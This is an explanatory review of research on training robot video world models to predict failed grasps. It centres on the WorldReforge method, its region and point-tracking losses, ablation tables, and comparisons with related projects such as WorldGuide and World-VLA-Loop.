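A failed grasp can leave a cup where it was, push it across the table or tip it over. Zhao and colleagues developed WorldReforge to teach world models to distinguish these outcomes. This training method uses a simulator's record of the object's position at every moment.

### Models that move the gripper but not the object

The first experiment tested five pretrained models on 1,200 simulated clips, each about a second long. Each model receives the first image and the robot's actions, then predicts the next 16 frames from one camera on the robot's wrist and two beside the robot. A tracking program follows points on the object and the gripper through the predicted video. The error is the average distance in pixels between these points and their true positions.

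For comparison, they scored a copy of the first frame, in which nothing moves:

| Model | Object error | Object error in the last frame | Gripper error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first frame | 9.38 | 14.42 | 9.47 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 14.64 | 9.54 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 14.69 | 9.63 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 8.40 | 13.30 | 7.42 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 | 14.65 | 5.87 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 8.63 | 13.94 | 6.32 |

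The best model on object motion, Cosmos3 Edge, beat the copy by only 10.4%. DreamDojo and LingBot-VA did slightly worse than the copy. Their gripper errors were also no better than the copy's, so the problem may be simpler than a lack of failures in their training data. They may not have responded to the robot's actions at all. Zhao and colleagues had to add new inputs to DreamDojo for these actions, and the weights on the inputs start at zero, so the actions may have had no effect on its predictions before further training.

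Nano, one of Nvidia's Cosmos3 models, had 38% lower gripper error than the copy (a still image), but only 3% lower object error. Even that small advantage may come mostly from the wrist camera, which makes the object appear to move whenever the arm does. In the third of clips where the object moved least (under 4.5 mm), Nano's object error was 6.23 pixels and the copy's was 7.73. In the third where it moved furthest (over 13.6 mm), Nano did worse than the copy, with an error of 12.05 pixels against 10.37.

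This differs from optimism bias, because the typical mistake was to leave the object near its starting position.

More ordinary video may not solve the problem. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained Nano on up to 30,000 hours of first-person video of people handling objects. They gave it a drawn skeleton of the person's arms and hands, then measured how well the predicted outlines of hands and objects overlapped the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Extrapolating from their results, they expect the score to level off at about 0.80 for hands and 0.57 for objects.

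### Shifting, turning and mistiming a grasp

To create the Reforge dataset, Zhao and colleagues started from successful simulated grasps. They shifted the hand, rotated it or closed the fingers at the wrong time, then ran each altered grasp in the simulator. This produced 62,125 trajectories with 96 objects. Of these, 51,964 have shifts, 5,720 have rotations, 4,356 have timing changes and 85 are unaltered.

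Only 13,577 trajectories (22%) are failure-related, so an altered grasp often didn't lead to a failure. Xu and colleagues also found this with CureWM. The main training set contains 25,600 short segments, of which 45% are failure-related, a larger share than in the full dataset.

The simulator also records when the fingers touch the object and whether it slides, turns, tilts or slips from the grip. Another 300 failures, kept for testing, come from a real robot arm handling ten kinds of object, including fruit, drink containers and plush toys.

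### Reweighting within an image

The standard loss averages the error over every position in the video, so each region counts in proportion to its area. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMPACT* that a model can reduce this loss and produce coherent videos while still predicting the small area around the object badly.

WorldReforge adds a second loss that covers only this area:

L_region = Σₚ M(p) e(p) / Σₚ M(p)

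Here p is a position in the compressed video, e(p) is the squared error there, and M(p) is the fraction of that position inside a box around the object. The simulator supplies the box, which extends two pixels beyond the object's projected outline in each of the two side views. Dividing by the total of M makes the loss an average over the box, whatever its size.

Suppose the object covers 2% of the image and has an error of 0.50, while the background has an error of 0.10. The whole-image loss is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.108. Halving the object's error lowers it by only 0.005, and the model could gain as much by drawing the background about 5% more accurately. The next table adds the region loss with a weight of 0.172, the value used for Nano, and ignores factors that depend on the noise level:

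| | Whole-image loss | Region loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original error | 0.108 | 0.50 | 0.194 |
| Object's error halved | 0.103 | 0.25 | 0.146 |
| Reduction | 5% | 50% | 25% |

Halving the object's error now lowers the loss by 0.048, nearly ten times as much as before. This reweighting resembles counting each of the five failed grasps twenty times, except that it adds weight to part of an image instead of to whole examples.

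Other researchers have had mixed results with this kind of reweighting. Tang and colleagues find the important region from the model's own attention to the object's name in the instruction, and give it up to five times the normal weight. This raised the overall score of a robot model based on Wan 2.2 from 58.65 to 61.54 out of 100, and a more precise map of the region raised it to 62.46. But that score combines 16 measures, including visual quality, so it doesn't isolate the object's motion. (*DeltaWorld* (2026) finds the region by comparing representations of the image with and without the area where the robot touches the object.)

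Dong and colleagues measured objects separately and found that reweighting barely helped, raising the object score from 0.513 to 0.516, a difference smaller than the typical variation between random seeds. Adding extra noise to the region during training raised the score to 0.526, because the model could no longer restore the object by copying its local appearance. Using both methods gave 0.532.

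### Following the same point across frames

WorldReforge's other added loss concerns motion. For a spot on a bottle's label that the wrist camera can see in the first frame, the method compares the model's internal features at that spot with the features at every position in a later frame. It predicts the spot's location in the later frame by averaging these positions, giving the most weight to those with the most similar features. The loss penalises the distance between this prediction and the true location, which the simulator calculates from the movements of the bottle and the camera.

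For example, suppose only two positions are plausible. The correct one has a similarity of 0.9, and another, 10 pixels away, has a similarity of 0.7. With the settings used in training, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the predicted location is off by 1.2 pixels. To reduce the error, the model has to make its features for the label more distinct from those around it.

With the simulator's true positions, Nano's object error was 6.59 pixels. When Zhao and colleagues replaced them with positions estimated by a tracking program, the error was 6.87 pixels, no better than with the region loss alone (6.84). Both losses apply only during training, so they don't slow the finished model.

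### Most of the improvement came from the data

To separate the effects of the data and the losses, the team trained each model on the same segments with and without the added losses:

| Model | Measure | Pretrained | New data | New data and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | Object error | 9.07 | 6.81 | 6.51 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | Gripper error | 5.87 | 2.18 | 2.12 |
| LingBot-VA | Object error | 9.60 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
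| LingBot-VA | Gripper error | 9.63 | 2.28 | 2.25 |
| DreamDojo | Object error | 9.57 | 11.81 | 11.62 |
| DreamDojo | Gripper error | 9.54 | 7.62 | 7.61 |

Nano's object error fell by 28.2% in total. The data alone reduced it by 24.9%, and adding the losses reduced the remaining error by 4.4%. The losses did not change LingBot-VA's average object error. In a smaller experiment with Nano, each loss helped about equally and using both helped more, but the total gain was only 0.43 pixels.

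On nine objects absent from the new training data, Nano's error fell by 35.0%, from 9.86 to 6.41 pixels. Its final error on familiar objects was similar, at 6.57 pixels. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just memorised how particular objects move, although all the clips came from the same simulator.

DreamDojo is the clearest exception. Its gripper predictions improved, but its object error rose by about a fifth, leaving it well above the error of a still image. Perhaps the model used to leave everything in place and then learned to move objects, but often moved them wrongly.

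Zhao and colleagues also compared counterfactual branches. For 100 pairs of recordings with the same first image but different actions, they calculated

E = average of [ (B̂ − Â) − (B − A) ]²

where A and B are the real videos, Â and B̂ are the predictions, and the average covers every pixel. A copy of the first frame predicts no difference between the two actions and has an error of 6.06 (in thousandths). The pretrained Nano did worse, at 7.35, so the differences it predicted were less accurate than predicting none. Training with the new data and losses reduced its error by 43.3%, to 4.17. The data alone reduced it to 4.34.

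This measure has the same weakness as the standard loss. It covers the whole image, and much of the difference between two videos comes from the arm and the moving wrist camera. In the same pairs, Nano's gripper error fell by 61% and its object error by 25%, so better predictions of the arm may explain much of the 43.3%.

The evidence from real video is similarly limited. On 100 clips of real failures, Nano's pixel accuracy rose by 0.68 dB, or about 14% less squared error. The team didn't measure object motion in these clips, so the gain could come from the arm or the background. LingBot-VA's pixel accuracy also rose on the real failures, but an automatic judge found 58% of its videos free of obvious defects, down from 83%.

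### Failed contact and successful holding

Besides failures, the new data introduced the models to the simulator, its cameras and the robot's actions. To isolate the effect of the failures, Zhao and colleagues trained Nano on four sets of 1,536 segments. One set contained only segments in which the gripper kept hold of an object. The other three replaced half of these segments with failed contacts. Some failures ended with the gripper at least partly closed and others with it open.

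The table gives the object error on each kind of clip. The last column covers the whole simulated test set.

| Training data | Failed contact, gripper closed | Failed contact, gripper open | Successful holding | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 12.05 | 7.98 | 11.79 | 9.07 |
| Holding only | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 | 7.70 |
| Half holding, half closed-gripper failures | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 | 7.06 |
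| Half holding, half open-gripper failures | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 | 7.31 |
| Half holding, a quarter of each failure | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 | 7.25 |

Training only on successful holding lowered the overall error from 9.07 to 7.70. That is about two thirds of the improvement from the best mixture, so most of the benefit didn't depend on failed contacts. But the same training raised the error from 12.05 to 12.78 when the gripper closed without securing the object. Replacing half of the successes with closed-gripper failures lowered the error in those cases to 10.48 with the same amount of data.

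Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model learns different things from successful and failed grasps. A firmly held object moves with the gripper, so the model mainly has to keep the two together. When a grasp fails, the object's movement depends on where the fingers touch it and how it slides or tips. Training only on successes gave the best predictions for held objects, and every mixture of successes and failures made those predictions slightly worse.

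The division is imperfect, since closed-gripper failures improved predictions for open-gripper contact more than open-gripper failures did. The paper reports one result for each mixture, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Matched failures and near misses

Two other projects also train on recorded failures, unlike the method of Tu and colleagues, which scores imagined ones. Both projects use the world model to improve a robot's policy, and neither requires a record of where the object went.

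WorldGuide, by Liu and colleagues, gets its simulated failures by disturbing the robot's movements or the objects' positions, and by running policies that are only partly trained. The policies' failures include subtle mistakes, such as releasing an object too early. An AI model watches each video and marks when the failure begins. The method then pairs a successful clip with the most similar-looking failed clip from the same task, at about the same stage. If d is the distance between the two predicted futures, the added loss is

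max(0, 0.7 − d)

so the model is penalised until the futures are at least 0.7 apart. Afterwards, the frozen model helps train the policy by penalising actions whose predicted results differ from those of a successful demonstration. The robot doesn't need the world model once training is over.

On 12 simulated two-armed tasks, the policy succeeded 80.1% of the time without a world model and 85.7% with the full method. Pairing successes with random failures from the same task lowered the rate to 78.3%, which is worse than using no world model. Random pairs differ in the layout of the scene and how far the task has progressed, so the model can tell them apart without learning what made the grasp fail. Adding failures can therefore create a new shortcut if their context reveals the outcome.

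In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) focus on near misses, in which a small error in the gripper's position makes an otherwise good attempt fail. They collect these by shifting the robot's target positions, by having people steer the robot and by recording the policy's own attempts. For a new task, they use about 50 successes and 50 near misses. The world model learns to predict a success score along with the video.

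With near misses in the training data, the predicted video showed the correct outcome in 90% to 92% of cases on three tasks, compared with 54% to 66% without them. If about half of the test clips were failures, a model that always showed success would score around 50%. Leaving out the near misses also removed about half of the training data for each task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on failures.

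World-VLA-Loop also collects new failures as the policy changes. After training a policy inside the world model, the team runs it on the real robot and adds the new attempts to the world model's training data. In the first round, a policy for pushing a cube learned to move in front of it because the world model mispredicted the result of that movement. The new recordings helped correct this, and after two rounds the policy's success rate on the real robot had risen from 26.7% to 53.3%.
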